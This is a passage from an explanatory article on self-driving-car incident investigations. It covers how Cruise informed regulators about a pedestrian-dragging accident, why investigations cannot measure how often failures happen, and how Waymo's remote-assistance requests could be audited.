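Cruise's handling of its accident was worse. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired to investigate. In those meetings, Cruise's staff relied on a video instead of describing what had happened, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel, which had not interviewed the regulators, concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not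 establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the meetings. The published version of Exponent's analysis omits much of the technical detail, including some of the criteria for choosing a response to a collision.

These investigations are strong evidence that particular failures can happen in complete systems on real roads. They cannot establish how often, because investigators select cases for their consequences. There would normally be no public record of an abstention that prevented a collision or a wrong label that did no harm.

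Waymo also argues that, without an expert review, nobody can always be certain whether a stopped car needed help. A company could learn more by recording what the car would have done without help and comparing it with the remote worker's answer. This would not settle every case, since the worker can be wrong too, but it would show how often the request changed the decision. Screening programmes have a better check, because biopsies and later cancer diagnoses can show which scans were wrongly marked normal.
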